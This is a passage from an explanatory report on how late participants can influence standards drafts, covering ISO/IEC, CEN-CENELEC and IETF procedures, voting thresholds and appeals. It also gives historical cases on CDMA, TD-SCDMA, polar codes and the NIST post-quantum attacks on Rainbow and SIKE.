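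Liaison organisations must be non-profit and international. A single fire service would not qualify, but a federation of fire services from many countries might. After the federation applies, the ISO or IEC central office consults the national body in the country where the federation has its headquarters. Two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote must then approve the application. When an organisation applies for category C late in a project, the members consider what it can still add, so the application should describe the test data or expertise that the group lacks. The procedure also takes time that a late applicant may not have.

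Once a liaison organisation is admitted, the committee must treat its comments like those of a national body. But its refusal to support the draft carries less weight than a national body's, because the committee does not have to regard it as sustained opposition.

Four organisations have easier access in Europe. They represent consumers (ANEC), environmental groups (ECOS), workers (ETUC) and small businesses (SBS). According to CEN-CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), they can join any technical committee as observers and send experts to any working group. Every voter can see their formal opinions on a draft while the ballot is open, but the opinions do not affect the result of the vote. CEN's *2025 Report to the European Commission* records 57 such opinions that year, 15 of them unfavourable. Committees have promised to consider and reply to these opinions, particularly the unfavourable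 ones.

ETUC, in its part of the same CEN-CENELEC presentation, says opinions have "limited teeth" and that it rarely uses them. It has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff for standards work and about 14 to 17 experts on technical committees, so it has to choose projects that directly affect workers and that it has the capacity to follow for several years. A latecomer with similar concerns may still do better to take its evidence to one of the four than to seek its own status. ETUC already works on firefighting equipment, so the fire service might find an ally there.

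CEN and CENELEC offer researchers another route, the "project liaison", which lets a representative of a research project take part as an expert in committees and working groups. CEN reports twelve new project liaisons in 2025, including two with JTC 21.

### Comments on a committee draft

Countries outside the working group can first comment formally on the text at the committee stage. ISO and IEC normally allow eight weeks for comments and can extend this to 16. Participating members, observers and liaison organisations can all submit comments, which may still change a requirement, a test or sometimes a design choice.

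Members of the public usually cannot read a draft before the public enquiry. In JTC 21, according to ETUC, confidentiality rules keep its details private until then, and anyone interested earlier has to approach their national body. A latecomer therefore needs a place on the mirror committee, or at least a contact there.

The international committee has to respond to every comment it receives, but it does not have to agree with any of them. Its secretariat has to show the action taken on each one. If the mirror committee rejects the fire service's comment, the international committee will never see it and does not have to respond.

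A latecomer therefore mostly has to convince one national committee, which may take a few meetings. The comment should be submitted in writing before the deadline. ISO/IEC discourage delegates from raising substantial new points at a meeting, because the other delegations cannot then consult people at home. If the chair is still unsure after the meeting whether there is consensus, a two-thirds majority of the participating members voting can be enough to send a revised draft to the enquiry stage.

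### Comments at the public enquiry

During the public enquiry, anyone can read the complete draft and comment on it through a national body. CEN reports that 31 of its national bodies, or 91.2%, have an online platform for comments on national drafts. Many also list open European drafts. For example, CYS, the national body of Cyprus, listed a JTC 21 draft on computer vision with a deadline of 6 July 2026. Commenters should go by the national deadline rather than the end of the 12-week European vote, because the national body needs time to agree on its own position.

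The European timetable changed in the last quarter of 2026. In May, CEN-CENELEC's *Webinar for Standards Drafters* (2026) still showed eight weeks for translation before the ballot could begin. Under the new timetable, national bodies have four weeks to prepare, and the enquiry can then start with the English text alone. The French and German translations may arrive four weeks after that, which leaves people who rely on them only eight weeks to comment.

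An enquiry comment can still correct the text but will rarely change the design. In ISO and IEC, the secretariat must publish a report within 12 weeks of the vote, with an observation on each comment. In CEN and CENELEC, the technical committee remains responsible for the decision on each comment, even if a working group does the detailed work. If the committee holds a meeting to resolve the comments, it should make it as easy as possible for commenters to attend, for instance online. A latecomer should ask to attend, because a brief explanation may clear up a comment that looks unclear on paper.

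From 2027 the committee will have less time for this. Within six weeks of a positive enquiry, it will have to tell CEN-CENELEC's central office whether to publish the draft, hold a formal vote or do something else. If it says nothing, the office will go ahead with publication. The committee still has to consider every comment, but six weeks is short if there are several hundred of them. A comment that needs further research is then likely to wait for the next edition. (The standards for the EU's AI Act have a special fast procedure.)

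### Objections in the IETF

A newcomer can object during the IETF's last call without anyone's permission. Under rough consensus, as Resnick describes it, the group has to address the objection but does not have to accommodate it.

To address an objection without changing the draft, the participants have to be able to explain why they are leaving it as it is. Suppose an IETF group is designing the message that a smoke alarm sends. During last call, a newcomer objects that an attacker could record an old message and replay it to empty a building. The group might answer that the objection is mistaken, because every message carries a time stamp that the receiver checks. Or it might accept that the attack is possible but answer that preventing it would halve the alarm's battery life. The newcomer may think this is a terrible trade-off, but the group has considered the objection, and the chair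 can still find rough consensus.

Bradner's *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures* (1998) lists four grounds on which a chair may reject or defer a contribution:

- The group has settled the topic, and the contribution repeats information it already had.
- The group has settled the topic, and the information is new but too minor to affect the decision.
- The group has not yet opened the topic for discussion.
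- The topic is outside the group's charter.

Important new information about a settled topic falls under none of these if the topic is within the charter. The chair still decides what counts as minor, and a chair keen to finish may dismiss quite a lot. A late objector should therefore make clear what is new. It helps to link to the earlier discussion, summarise its conclusion fairly and then give the fact the group lacked at the time. This takes some reading, but no travel or membership fee.

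### Writing a comment that a group can accept

A working group that has 300 comments to resolve in three days will spend only a few minutes on most of them. The easiest comments to accept are those that it can check quickly and copy into the draft. They have four parts:

- the *clause* that needs to change, down to the sentence
- the *defect*, meaning what goes wrong when someone follows the text as written
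- the *evidence* that this happens or could happen
- the *replacement text*, in the style of the rest of the draft

This example is invented, including the clause numbers and test results. Clause 7.3 of a draft standard on AI risk management reads, "The provider shall test the system for the identified risks before placing it on the market."

| Part | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
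| Clause | The section on risk | Clause 7.3, first sentence |
| Defect | The requirements are far too weak for modern AI. | The clause requires tests before the first release but not after an update. A provider could replace the model a week later and still conform. |
| Evidence | Many experts are worried about this. | We tested a recruitment tool before and after an update. The share of qualified applicants with a career break whom it wrongly rejected rose from 4% to 11%. The test data are attached. |
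| Replacement text | Strengthen this section. | Add: "The provider shall repeat these tests before releasing a version with a changed model. It may omit a test if it documents why the change cannot affect the risk concerned." |

A working group can discuss a comment straight away if it identifies a problem and proposes a solution. If a comment does neither, the group can do little except write "noted", because it would have to find the problem and work out the solution itself. This holds even if both commenters have the same worry and the less specific one knows more about AI.

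Providers would object to repeating every test after a trivial change, so the last sentence of the strong version allows them to skip a test if they can justify it. The group can also accept only part of the proposal, such as requiring new tests for just the most serious risks, so a latecomer should decide in advance which parts it can give up.

Only one national body needs to submit a comment of this kind. If the working group agrees, it adds the new sentence to the draft without counting the countries for and against. A technical change requires another ballot, which is a good reason to keep the proposal short and explain why it cannot wait.

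### Persuading countries to vote no

A latecomer whose comment fails can try to defeat the draft at the ballot. ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC don't count abstentions, and they set the following thresholds.

| Body | Conditions for approval |
|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | At least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. |
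| CEN | At least 55% of the votes are in favour, and the countries in favour have at least 65% of the population of all the countries that voted. |
| CENELEC | A majority of the votes are in favour, and so are at least 71% of the weighted votes. |

ISO and IEC apply the same conditions at the enquiry and in the final ballot. All national bodies can vote, whether or not they belong to the committee, but only participating members' votes count toward the two-thirds majority.

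Suppose that 30 participating members vote on the smoke alarm standard at the enquiry, when ISO calls the text a draft international standard. Twenty approvals are exactly two-thirds, which meets the first condition. But if the other ten vote against and nobody else votes, a third of all votes are negative and the draft fails the second condition. Eight negative votes would be more than a quarter of the 30, so the draft needs 23 approvals if only these members vote. With 20, it passes only if enough other national bodies also vote in favour.

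ISO/IEC also disregard a negative vote if the country gives no technical reasons for it. The table shows how much these details matter.

| Participating members | Other national bodies | In favour, among participating members | Against, among all votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 yes, 7 no | None vote | 76.7% | 23.3% | Approved |
| 22 yes, 8 no | None vote | 73.3% | 26.7% | Rejected |
| 22 yes, 8 no, of which one gives no technical reasons | None vote | 75.9% | 24.1% | Approved |
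| 22 yes, 8 no | 2 yes | 73.3% | 25.0% | Approved |
| 20 yes, 10 no | 10 yes | 66.7% | 25.0% | Approved |
| 17 yes, 7 no, 6 abstain | None vote | 70.8% | 29.2% | Rejected |

A latecomer may find it slightly easier to persuade six doubtful countries to abstain, as in the last row, than to find an eighth that will vote no. This is because ISO/IEC encourage a country to abstain if it lacks expertise or cannot agree on a position at home.

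The fire service would still need a coalition, because it would have to convince seven or eight mirror committees, each with its own companies, meetings and often its own language. Even ETUC, which has members across Europe, says it does not have 34 experts, one for each CEN and CENELEC member. The campaign also has to start early or take place privately, because while a text is out for ballot, both rulebooks forbid formally discussing it in official meetings or circulating positions on it through official IT tools.

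A European coalition opposing a draft can be smaller if its countries have large populations. For standards that the Commission has requested, CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* requires two counts, one of all members and one of those in the European Economic Area (the EU countries, Iceland and Norway). Germany, France and Italy have well over 35% of the area's population, so if all three voted no in CEN, the second count would fail even if every other country voted yes. In ISO, three negative votes out of 30 would not block a draft.

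A draft passes if the European Economic Area members approve it, even if the vote of the full membership fails. If the area's members reject a draft that the full membership approves, the committee and then the Technical Board look for a solution, and the area's members have the final say. A latecomer in Britain or Turkey can persuade its national body to vote no on a harmonised standard, but countries outside the area cannot block it by themselves.

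A successful campaign for no votes may also achieve less than its organisers hope. If a draft fails the ISO or IEC enquiry, the chair can send out a revised version for another eight-week vote or return it to the committee stage. The committee then has to consider the reasons for the negative votes, so the coalition should already have agreed on the text it wants instead. Otherwise, eight countries with unrelated objections can defeat the draft but may not like the next version any better.

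A single negative vote still matters because ISO/IEC require the committee to make every attempt to resolve it, and because it shows that the country considers the problem serious. The reasons for the vote must be technical. If it is unclear whether they are, the committee's secretary contacts the national body within two weeks, and any unresolved disagreement goes to the technical management board, which oversees all the committees. An objection such as "Clause 8 allows an alarm that tenants cannot hear through a closed bedroom door" should qualify as technical, while "This standard is unfair to tenants" may not.

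### Appeals

An appeal challenges a decision that a committee has already made. In ISO and IEC, only national bodies can appeal, and they must do so within eight weeks of the decision. An appeal against a subcommittee goes to its parent committee, and one against a technical committee goes to the technical management board. A final appeal goes to the ISO Council or the IEC Board.

A participating member can appeal on the grounds that the committee broke the rules or that its decision harms international trade, safety, health or the environment. However, appeals about drafts are admissible only if they raise a question of principle or if the draft's content could damage the reputation of ISO or IEC. A disagreement about the best place for a smoke sensor would not normally qualify.

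A national body that appeals must document its case fully, which can take a lot of staff time, but the appeal body must then give it a decision. The technical management board takes up the matter at its next meeting and invites both sides to argue their case online. On further appeal, the ISO Council or IEC Board has 12 weeks to decide.

The committee continues its work during an appeal, up to and including the final ballot, so an appeal does not give a latecomer extra time to improve the text. In Europe, an appeal can delay a standard after a positive formal vote, because the Technical Board does not confirm the approval while the appeal is pending.

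The IETF allows individuals to appeal a decision within two months of its becoming public. They first raise the matter with the working group's chair and can then take it to the responsible area director, the IESG and finally the Internet Architecture Board, a separate oversight committee.

An appeal is most likely to succeed when there is a clear procedural fault. If the smoke alarm committee never answered the comment about trial fires, the national body can point to the rule that required a reply. If the committee studied the results, then explained and recorded why it disagreed, the fire service will probably have to wait for the next edition or take its proposal to a rival standards body.

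## When did late-arriving firms and countries get their technology adopted?

The best-known stories of newcomers getting a whole technology adopted, rather than a clause or a test, come from mobile telephony. They include Qualcomm's CDMA in the early 1990s, China's TD-SCDMA around 2000 and the polar codes Huawei promoted for 5G in 2016. Of these three, only Qualcomm was clearly late for the decision it wanted to change.

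### Qualcomm's CDMA in the United States

In the late 1980s, mobile networks in the largest American cities were running out of capacity. In September 1988, the operators' trade group, the Cellular Telecommunications Industry Association (CTIA), published its requirements for a digital replacement, the first of which was ten times the capacity of the existing analog system. A committee of the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), which writes the standards, then had to decide how phones would share the available frequencies.

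Motorola and AT&T wanted to give each call its own narrow channel. Ericsson proposed time division multiple access (TDMA), in which several calls take turns on one channel, and Tech Monitor reported that the CTIA preferred Ericsson's system. The TIA chose TDMA in January 1989. *Cellular Phone Pact Reached* (The New York Times, 1989) reports that the CTIA's directors unanimously endorsed the decision on 23 January. The standard was still unfinished, with at least four other major issues open according to Tech Monitor, but the main design choice was settled.

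Five months later, in June 1989, Qualcomm, a four-year-old company from San Diego, presented a different design at a CTIA forum in Chicago. The design, code division multiple access (CDMA), lets all phones transmit at the same time over the same wide band. Each phone combines its signal with its own code, which the receiver uses to pick the signal out. Bradsher (1990), in *Can Cellular Phone Companies Agree On a New Standard for Transmission?*, compares this to following one voice in a crowded room.

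Qualcomm's *An Overview of the Application of Code Division Multiple Access (CDMA)* (1992) gives the arithmetic behind the company's capacity claims. An analog call occupied 30 kHz. To avoid interference, operators could use each channel in only about one in seven cells (a cell is the area one base station covers). A call therefore took up 30 × 7 = 210 kHz of spectrum per cell. TDMA fitted three calls into each channel, which reduced the spectrum per call to 70 kHz. With CDMA, every cell could use the whole band, and Qualcomm claimed up to one call per 10 kHz, or about 20 times the analog capacity.

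CDMA's weak point was transmission power, because its phones share a band and a phone near the base station can drown out one far away. Bradsher reported that CDMA phones would need at least 50 power levels, compared with seven in the analog phones of the time, and that some experts doubted the system would cope with the interference in a large city.

RCR Wireless' *Wireless Industry Person of the Year Irwin Jacobs* says the industry gave Qualcomm a "chilling reception". Several companies had already invested heavily in TDMA. Ericsson was the most persistent opponent. One of its directors complained in the Los Angeles Times' *PacTel Cellular Takes a Gamble on Technology* (1990) that CDMA was unproven and had not been part of the tests that led to the standard. The CTIA's spokesman warned that more disputes could delay the industry's growth and make digital equipment more expensive.

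Qualcomm responded by demonstrating a working CDMA system to industry executives in San Diego on 7 November 1989, using equipment on two towers and in a van, as IEEE Spectrum's *Irwin Jacobs* recounts. It ran another demonstration in New York in 1990 with the operator Nynex. PacTel Cellular, the country's second-largest mobile operator, also backed CDMA, although its president had recommended TDMA to the CTIA.

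Qualcomm gained more allies in August 1990, when AT&T and the operators Nynex and Ameritech announced that they would develop CDMA systems. By April 1991, Motorola and Nokia had also signed development agreements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cellular Breakthrough*. AT&T and Motorola had been on the losing side in January 1989, which may have made them more willing to support a challenger. Ericsson's *The launch of CDMA* quotes another explanation, that Motorola wanted to use CDMA to shut out Ericsson and Nokia. There is reason to doubt this, since Ericsson is not a neutral source and Nokia was one of Qualcomm's partners.

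Qualcomm also had an unusually good argument for reopening a closed issue, because the chosen technology would initially fall short of the industry's own written requirement. The operators had asked for ten times the analog capacity, and TDMA, the committee's choice, would at first provide three times. Some operators worried that TDMA would not meet their needs, as the head of a CDMA industry group later told RCR Wireless.

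In 1991 it tested a larger network in San Diego, with six cell sites and 70 mobile units, and it presented the results to the CTIA on 5 December. The formal process then moved quickly:

- On 6 January 1992, the CTIA's board asked the TIA to prepare to accept proposals for wideband systems such as CDMA, as a separate effort that would not dilute the work on TDMA.
- On 5 March, the TIA set up a new subcommittee, TR45.5, to write standards for this kind of system.
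- On 28 March, Qualcomm submitted a document introducing its proposed specification.
- In the summer of 1993, the TIA adopted CDMA as *a* North American digital standard, under the name IS-95.

The CTIA still preferred TDMA when it asked for the separate effort. Microwave Journal reports that the CTIA endorsed TDMA as the preferred standard that same month.

Qualcomm arrived five months after the committee chose TDMA and never got it to reverse that choice. It was early in the new subcommittee, because it supplied the proposal and had already tested most of the design. Qualcomm got a second draft started but did not change the first, so the case is a weaker example of a latecomer changing a draft than its reputation suggests.

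The market took longer to convince. In January 1992 Qualcomm's chief executive, Irwin Jacobs, promised commercial service within 12 months. *Jacobs's Patter* (Hardy, 1996) found that Jacobs was wrong by about 40 months. He had originally claimed that CDMA had up to 40 times the capacity of analog. By 1996 he was predicting about 15 times, Motorola put the figure at eight, and an executive who favoured TDMA put it at two or three. A CDMA base station cost about $300,000, compared with $80,000 for TDMA.

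Six years later, operators had launched CDMA in counties with about 90% of the US population, according to the FCC (2002), the American communications regulator, which counted a county even if only part of it had service. The two main TDMA operators were moving to GSM, the European digital standard, which also divides channels into time slots. Gandal, Salant and Waverman (2003) point out in *Standards in wireless telephone networks* that the two leading third-generation systems both used coding derived from CDMA. Ericsson had settled its long dispute with Qualcomm in March 1999, according to RCR Wireless' *Opposites Attract* (1999).

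### China's TD-SCDMA

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) called for proposals for third-generation (3G) mobile systems in 1997. China had no second-generation standard of its own, so its companies built equipment for foreign standards and its operators bought equipment that used them. On 29 June 1998, China submitted TD-SCDMA, a design from the China Academy of Telecommunications Technology. *Chinese institutions and standardization* (Kshetri, Palvia and Dai, 2011) reports that a minister and two vice-ministers signed the proposal.

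TD-SCDMA's main rivals were W-CDMA, which Nokia and Ericsson had developed, and Qualcomm's CDMA2000. All three separated calls by code. W-CDMA and CDMA2000 used one frequency band for sending and another for receiving, while TD-SCDMA used a single band and switched rapidly between sending and receiving. With TD-SCDMA, operators didn't need a matching pair of bands, and they could give more time to whichever direction carried more data. But it required very precise timing in phones and base stations, and its range was shorter.

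China seems to have submitted its proposal just in time. *Harmonization of Global Third Generation Mobile Systems* gives the closing date for proposals as June 1998, which left China a day to spare at most. The ITU had not yet chosen any radio technology. China was still a latecomer in that its companies had much less experience designing mobile systems than their rivals.

It made up for some of this through a partnership. In July 1998, Siemens agreed to develop TD-SCDMA jointly with Datang, a company that had split off from the Chinese academy. By early 2001, Siemens had invested $1 billion in the project.

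The ITU accepted TD-SCDMA, China's design, as one of five 3G radio interfaces on 5 November 1999 and gave final approval in May 2000. The first successful test took place in Beijing on 11 April 2001, almost a year after the approval. Qualcomm, by contrast, had to show a working system before its industry would even start a committee.

One reason may be that the ITU could accept the Chinese interface without rejecting another. The serious fight was between the supporters of W-CDMA and CDMA2000, and in early 1999 a patent dispute between Ericsson and Qualcomm looked as if it might derail the process. Once the ITU had decided to accept several interfaces, adding a Chinese one did the other companies fairly little harm, and rejecting it would have annoyed the government of a very large market.

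China came closer to being a latecomer in 3GPP, which turned the ITU's broad choices into detailed specifications. Organisations from outside China founded 3GPP in December 1998. 3GPP (1999) told the ITU that it planned to develop a radio system from four European, Japanese, American and Korean proposals, while China's TD-SCDMA would "also be considered". ITU's *Major progress in Beijing on standardization of IMT-2000* reports that by June 1999 engineers were aligning the Chinese design with a single-band mode that 3GPP already had. 3GPP accepted the result in March 2001. Tech Monitor describes it as a further option, "TDD Low Chip Rate", alongside the two existing modes.

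The Chinese state supplied the customers that TD-SCDMA still needed. *3G in China* reports that the government considered its home market large enough to justify an independent solution. In October 2002 it reserved 155 MHz of spectrum for TD-SCDMA and 60 MHz each for its two rivals, W-CDMA and CDMA2000. It also postponed awarding 3G licences several times. South Korea had a CDMA2000 network in October 2000 and Japan had a W-CDMA network a year later, but China Mobile only began a limited TD-SCDMA service in April 2008. The government awarded licences for all three standards in January 2009.

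The delay gave TD-SCDMA time to mature but left Chinese customers without 3G for years. Even then, TD-SCDMA remained a Chinese system. In 2008 only one operator used it, and about 100 handset models were available. A year earlier, W-CDMA already had 162 networks in 72 countries and more than 650 handset models. Kshetri and colleagues suggest that TD-SCDMA may well have been inefficient compared with more proven standards, but that official support made this matter less.

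The effort may have had more effect in the next generation. By 2009, 3GPP's 4G proposal had both a single-band and a two-band component, and China submitted an identical proposal to the ITU. Chinese companies were involved in 4G from the start, unlike in the previous generation.

### Polar codes in 5G

Radio signals pick up errors in transmission. A *channel code* adds extra bits to each message so that the receiver can correct those errors. 4G used turbo codes for user data and convolutional codes for control messages, which are short instructions such as when a phone should transmit. For 5G, 3GPP reconsidered both choices, and by 2016 the main candidates for user data were turbo codes, LDPC codes and polar codes.

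In low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, the sender adds check bits that make the sum of each small group of bits even. If the receiver gets 1, an unreadable bit, 1 and a check bit of 0, the unreadable bit must be 0, because a 1 would make the sum odd. Practical codes have many overlapping checks, and a decoder can work on many of them at once, which suits fast downloads. Robert Gallager described LDPC codes in the early 1960s, and by 2016 satellite television and Wi-Fi already used them.

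Polar codes are much newer, published in 2009 by the Turkish engineer Erdal Arıkan. They make some bits more reliable at the expense of others. Suppose a sender has two bits, A and B, and each transmission has a 50% chance of getting lost. The sender transmits B, plus a bit that is 0 if A and B are equal and 1 if they differ. The receiver decodes A first, which requires both transmissions and so succeeds 25% of the time. Given A, it can recover B from either transmission, which succeeds 75% of the time.

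Repeating this step with more bits pushes each position's chance towards 0% or 100%. The sender puts its data in the reliable positions and fills the others with zeros agreed in advance. This works well for short messages, but decoding long ones can be slow because a standard polar decoder has to go through the bits in order.

Huawei led the support for polar codes. In August 2016, it wanted them used for user data, and several large operators supported it, including China Mobile, Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom. Nokia, Qualcomm, Samsung and Intel preferred LDPC codes, as did the Chinese companies ZTE, Xiaomi and Oppo, so both sides included Chinese and Western companies. A third group, which included Ericsson, LG and Orange, wanted to keep turbo codes and add LDPC codes for the highest speeds.

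According to the chairman's notes from the August meeting, cited in AccelerComm's *Observations on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), the group would choose the code for user data at its next meeting, in Lisbon from 10 to 14 October. On 8 October, Huawei (2016) announced a successful field trial of polar codes, with both short and long packets and with moving receivers. Huawei's opponents focused on hardware. AccelerComm's *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), co-signed by Ericsson, Orange, LG, Sony and others, argued that polar codes carried a significant implementation risk. It quoted an observation the group had agreed on, that polar codes were implementable but had no commercial implementation yet.

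The argument continued at a meeting in Reno from 14 to 18 November, where companies were still comparing all three families of codes for short blocks. The group eventually chose LDPC codes for user data and polar codes for control messages. Signals Research's *The Politics of 5G Standardization* (2016) covers the Reno meetings.

The split had a decent technical case, because control messages are short and user data often comes in long blocks. It was also a convenient compromise, because Huawei got the technology it had invested in into the standard, while its opponents avoided using it where they thought the hardware risk was greatest. It is hard to tell how much each reason mattered.

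Of the three cases, this is the weakest evidence about latecomers. Polar codes were new, but 3GPP had not yet chosen a code, and Huawei was already an established participant there. If anything, the case illustrates what a former latecomer can do after years of building its position.

The commercial result was also more certain than in the other two cases, because an operator could choose not to buy CDMA or TD-SCDMA equipment, but a standard 5G phone has to support both polar and LDPC codes. Huawei may benefit through its patents. In a patent search, ABI Research's *5G NR coding schemes* (2022) found that Huawei held about 23% of granted polar code patents, while ownership of LDPC patents was spread evenly. ABI Research calls these results indicative, since the search did not establish which patents a 5G phone needs.

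### What helped the newcomers

| | CDMA | TD-SCDMA | Polar codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already settled | TDMA as the radio design | Nothing at the ITU; the main proposals at 3GPP | Nothing for 5G |
| Sense in which the proponent was late | To the draft and to the standards body | To the technology, and partly to 3GPP's work | None by 2016 |
| Evidence before adoption | Public demonstrations and a trial network | No successful test until after ITU approval | Huawei's own field trial |
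| Main allies | US operators, AT&T and Motorola | Chinese government and Siemens | Large operators in China and Europe |
| Result | A second standard | One of several standards | One of two codes, for control messages |

A working demonstration mattered most where the newcomer was latest. In 1989 the TIA could reasonably have dismissed CDMA as only a calculation. The main objection was that CDMA would not work in a real network, and the San Diego trial provided test results on that point. With only 70 mobile units, the trial could not show that CDMA would work for a million subscribers, but it was enough to justify a new committee.

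Operators were useful allies in all three cases, probably because they buy the equipment. Manufacturers have a reason to help standardise a design if several large operators say they want to buy it. PacTel and Nynex could also have gone ahead with CDMA without a TIA standard, because the FCC had ruled in 1987 that operators did not have to follow a particular standard. The industry was therefore likely to end up with some CDMA networks whatever the committee did, and a common specification would at least make them compatible with each other.

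The Chinese government could create demand for TD-SCDMA at home, which made it worthwhile for foreign companies to take part. The TD-SCDMA Forum, which promoted the standard from December 2000, included Motorola, Nortel and Siemens as well as the three main Chinese operators (Wang, 2005, *A Brief Introduction to the TD-SCDMA Forum*). But the government could not make operators elsewhere buy the system, and standards committees did not always accept its proposals. ISO rejected its WAPI proposal for wireless security in the same decade.

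China and Huawei also benefited from starting with a new generation of technology. Huawei would have had little chance of putting polar codes into 4G, because millions of phones already contained turbo decoders. Qualcomm, by contrast, had to challenge a choice the industry had just made for the same generation.

### Adding an option as a compromise

In each case, the latecomer's technology did not displace its leading rival. The TIA kept its TDMA standard, the ITU approved W-CDMA and CDMA2000 along with TD-SCDMA, and 3GPP gave LDPC codes a larger role than polar codes. Polar codes did replace the convolutional codes that 4G had used for most control messages, but 3GPP had already decided to reconsider those codes.

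Adding an option is often the easiest way to accommodate a late proposal, because the committee can keep its earlier choice. Companies that have invested in the first design can still sell it, so they have less reason to oppose the proposal. In the American case, the CTIA asked for an arrangement that would leave the TDMA work undisturbed.

A competing standard mostly burdens people other than its backers. Manufacturers have to develop two kinds of equipment and sell fewer of each. American digital phones could use TDMA or CDMA but not both, so travellers had to use the analog network in cities without their phone's standard. In 1996 Europe had 16 million digital phones and the United States had about 1.5 million. Some executives blamed the dispute over CDMA, but it was probably only part of the reason. Gandal and colleagues note that the FCC did not finish its first auction of spectrum for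 new digital services until March 1995, when every country in Europe already had a GSM operator.

*Evolving Technologies and Standards Regulation* (Cabral and Salant, 2009) shows that two standards can also be better for society than one. It models two firms that decide whether to share a standard and how much to spend on improving it. If they share, each benefits from the other's research and is tempted to leave the work to the other. For example, if the other firm has a 60% chance of finding an improvement, a firm's own research makes a difference only in the remaining 40% of cases. With separate standards, a firm gains from its own success even if its rival also succeeds. But the firms choose separate standards only if the immediate profit from sharing is small enough.

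The extra standard did relatively little harm in telephony because the networks were connected, so a CDMA customer could still call a TDMA customer. It would be a bigger problem for smoke alarms. If the committee allowed both a central hub and direct warnings between alarms, a household that bought one alarm of each type might have alarms that did not work together.

A latecomer's technology also has little chance of adoption if operators are not free to choose it. European countries had agreed on GSM for their second-generation networks, so operators there could not adopt CDMA, however good it was. Qualcomm later objected to Europe's plan to require W-CDMA for 3G, and the EU agreed to allow other ITU standards as well. But according to Cabral and Salant, regulators allocated the frequencies in a way that made CDMA2000 difficult to use, and no firm deployed it in the European 3G bands.

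A compromise that makes a technology optional suits a company better than a public-interest group. Qualcomm could make a lot of money from CDMA even if half the operators didn't use it. A fire service that wants every alarm to be loud enough to wake people gains much less from an optional louder alarm, because the manufacturers it is most worried about can leave it out.

### How typical are these cases?

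People remember these three technologies because committees adopted them, so these cases cannot show how often late proposals succeed or which tactics work. The regression results for 3GPP suggest that newcomers usually do worse than established firms. Qualcomm had a demonstration and support from operators, but dozens of companies whose proposals were never adopted may have had both as well.

Size and experience did not guarantee success in these contests. Motorola and AT&T were much larger than Qualcomm, but the TIA still turned down their design in 1989. Turbo codes had years of use in 4G and Ericsson's support, but 3GPP replaced them. Comparing winning and losing proposals is not very informative beyond that. It is hard to calculate a success rate even for the ITU, because some of the 16 proposals it received merged before it accepted five interfaces.

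Whether a latecomer seems to have succeeded also depends on when one looks. In September 1996, Hardy could reasonably ask whether Jacobs deserved praise or blame. CDMA was more than three years late, its launch in Los Angeles had 100 users, and a Stanford professor said that its developers had fundamental problems they did not know how to solve. By 2002, CDMA was one of the main American systems and the basis for 3G. TD-SCDMA, by contrast, looked like a triumph for a developing country in 2000 but had one operator eight years later.

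Even Qualcomm's success depended partly on luck. Jacobs believed that neither CDMA nor the company would survive without a working demonstration by the end of 1989. When the executives gathered that November, the equipment developed a fault, and Qualcomm says Jacobs dragged out his talk until the engineers fixed it. If they had needed another two hours, the TIA might have had no reason to set up a second committee.

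## When has a late objection changed or stopped a draft?

Qualcomm and Huawei each had a technology they wanted others to adopt. Many latecomers have only an objection, and would be happy for somebody else to fix the problem. With no product or patent to bargain with, they have to show that a draft is wrong or make it hard to go ahead without them. The first approach has worked very well in cryptography. Voting campaigns and long disagreements have helped stop drafts on voting machines and web privacy, but neither produced the standard the critics wanted.

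### Rainbow and SIKE

A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key cryptography that protects most messages and websites. In 2016 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, asked cryptographers to submit replacements. It published the submissions, invited anyone to try to break them, and narrowed the field over several rounds of review. By early 2022, Rainbow was one of three finalists for digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. SIKE was a reserve candidate for key exchange, the step in which two computers agree on a secret key.

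A Rainbow public key is a long list of quadratic equations with many unknowns, and a valid signature is a solution to them. Only the signer should be able to find one, because the signer knows a hidden structure that makes the equations easy to solve. In *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, Beullens (2022) showed how to expose part of that structure by solving a much smaller set of equations, after which the rest of the secret key is easy to recover.

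In SIKE, each computer takes a secret walk between mathematical objects called elliptic curves and publishes the curve where it ends up. Finding the walk from that curve alone seems to be very hard. But each computer also has to publish where the walk sends certain points, so that the two can arrive at the same key. Castryck and Decru, in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, used this extra information to find the walk. An attacker guesses a small part of the walk and checks the guess with a theorem by Ernst Kani.

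Checking small parts separately makes an enormous difference. Suppose a walk has 100 steps with three choices at each. Someone who can only test complete walks faces 3¹⁰⁰ possibilities, a number with 48 digits. Someone who can test each step separately needs at most 300 guesses. (The real attack is more complicated, but it gains its speed in much the same way.)

Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, lists times for the stronger versions of SIKE as well.

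| Design | NIST security level | Time to find the secret key |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, second-round version | 1 | 53 hours on average |
| SIKEp434 | 1 | 62 minutes |
| SIKEp503 | 2 | About 2 hours |
| SIKEp610 | 3 | About 8 hours |
| SIKEp751 | 5 | About 20 hours |

Beullens used a standard laptop, and the 62-minute attack on SIKE ran on a single processor core. Even the lowest security level, level 1, is supposed to be as hard to break as guessing a 128-bit key, which would take all the world's computers billions of years.

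The Rainbow paper appeared on 25 February 2022, just over four months before NIST announced its choices. NIST selected three other signature schemes. Two of them, Dilithium and Falcon, rely on the same branch of mathematics, and NIST announced a new call for signature schemes in its *Third Round Status Report* to diversify the set. SIKE advanced to a fourth round on 5 July, and the attack on it reached NIST's public forum 25 days later. SIKE's designers accepted that it was insecure. NIST published the first three standards from the competition in August 2024, and in March 2025 it chose HQC, another fourth-round candidate, for key exchange.

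The attacks did not discredit every related design. In May 2026 NIST advanced nine candidates from the new signature call to a third round. They include schemes from the same mathematical families as Rainbow and SIKE, according to Project Eleven's *Nine schemes advance to Round 3 of NIST's Additional Digital Signatures process* (2026).

### Why NIST could not ignore the attacks

Rainbow's designers had already responded to an earlier attack by Beullens. He had estimated how much computing a break would take, and they replied with their own estimate. Theirs accounted for computer memory differently, and by it all three versions of Rainbow still met the required security levels. Nobody could carry out the computation, so a reviewer could reasonably have sided with either party. The 2022 attack was much harder to dispute because it had found the key on a laptop.

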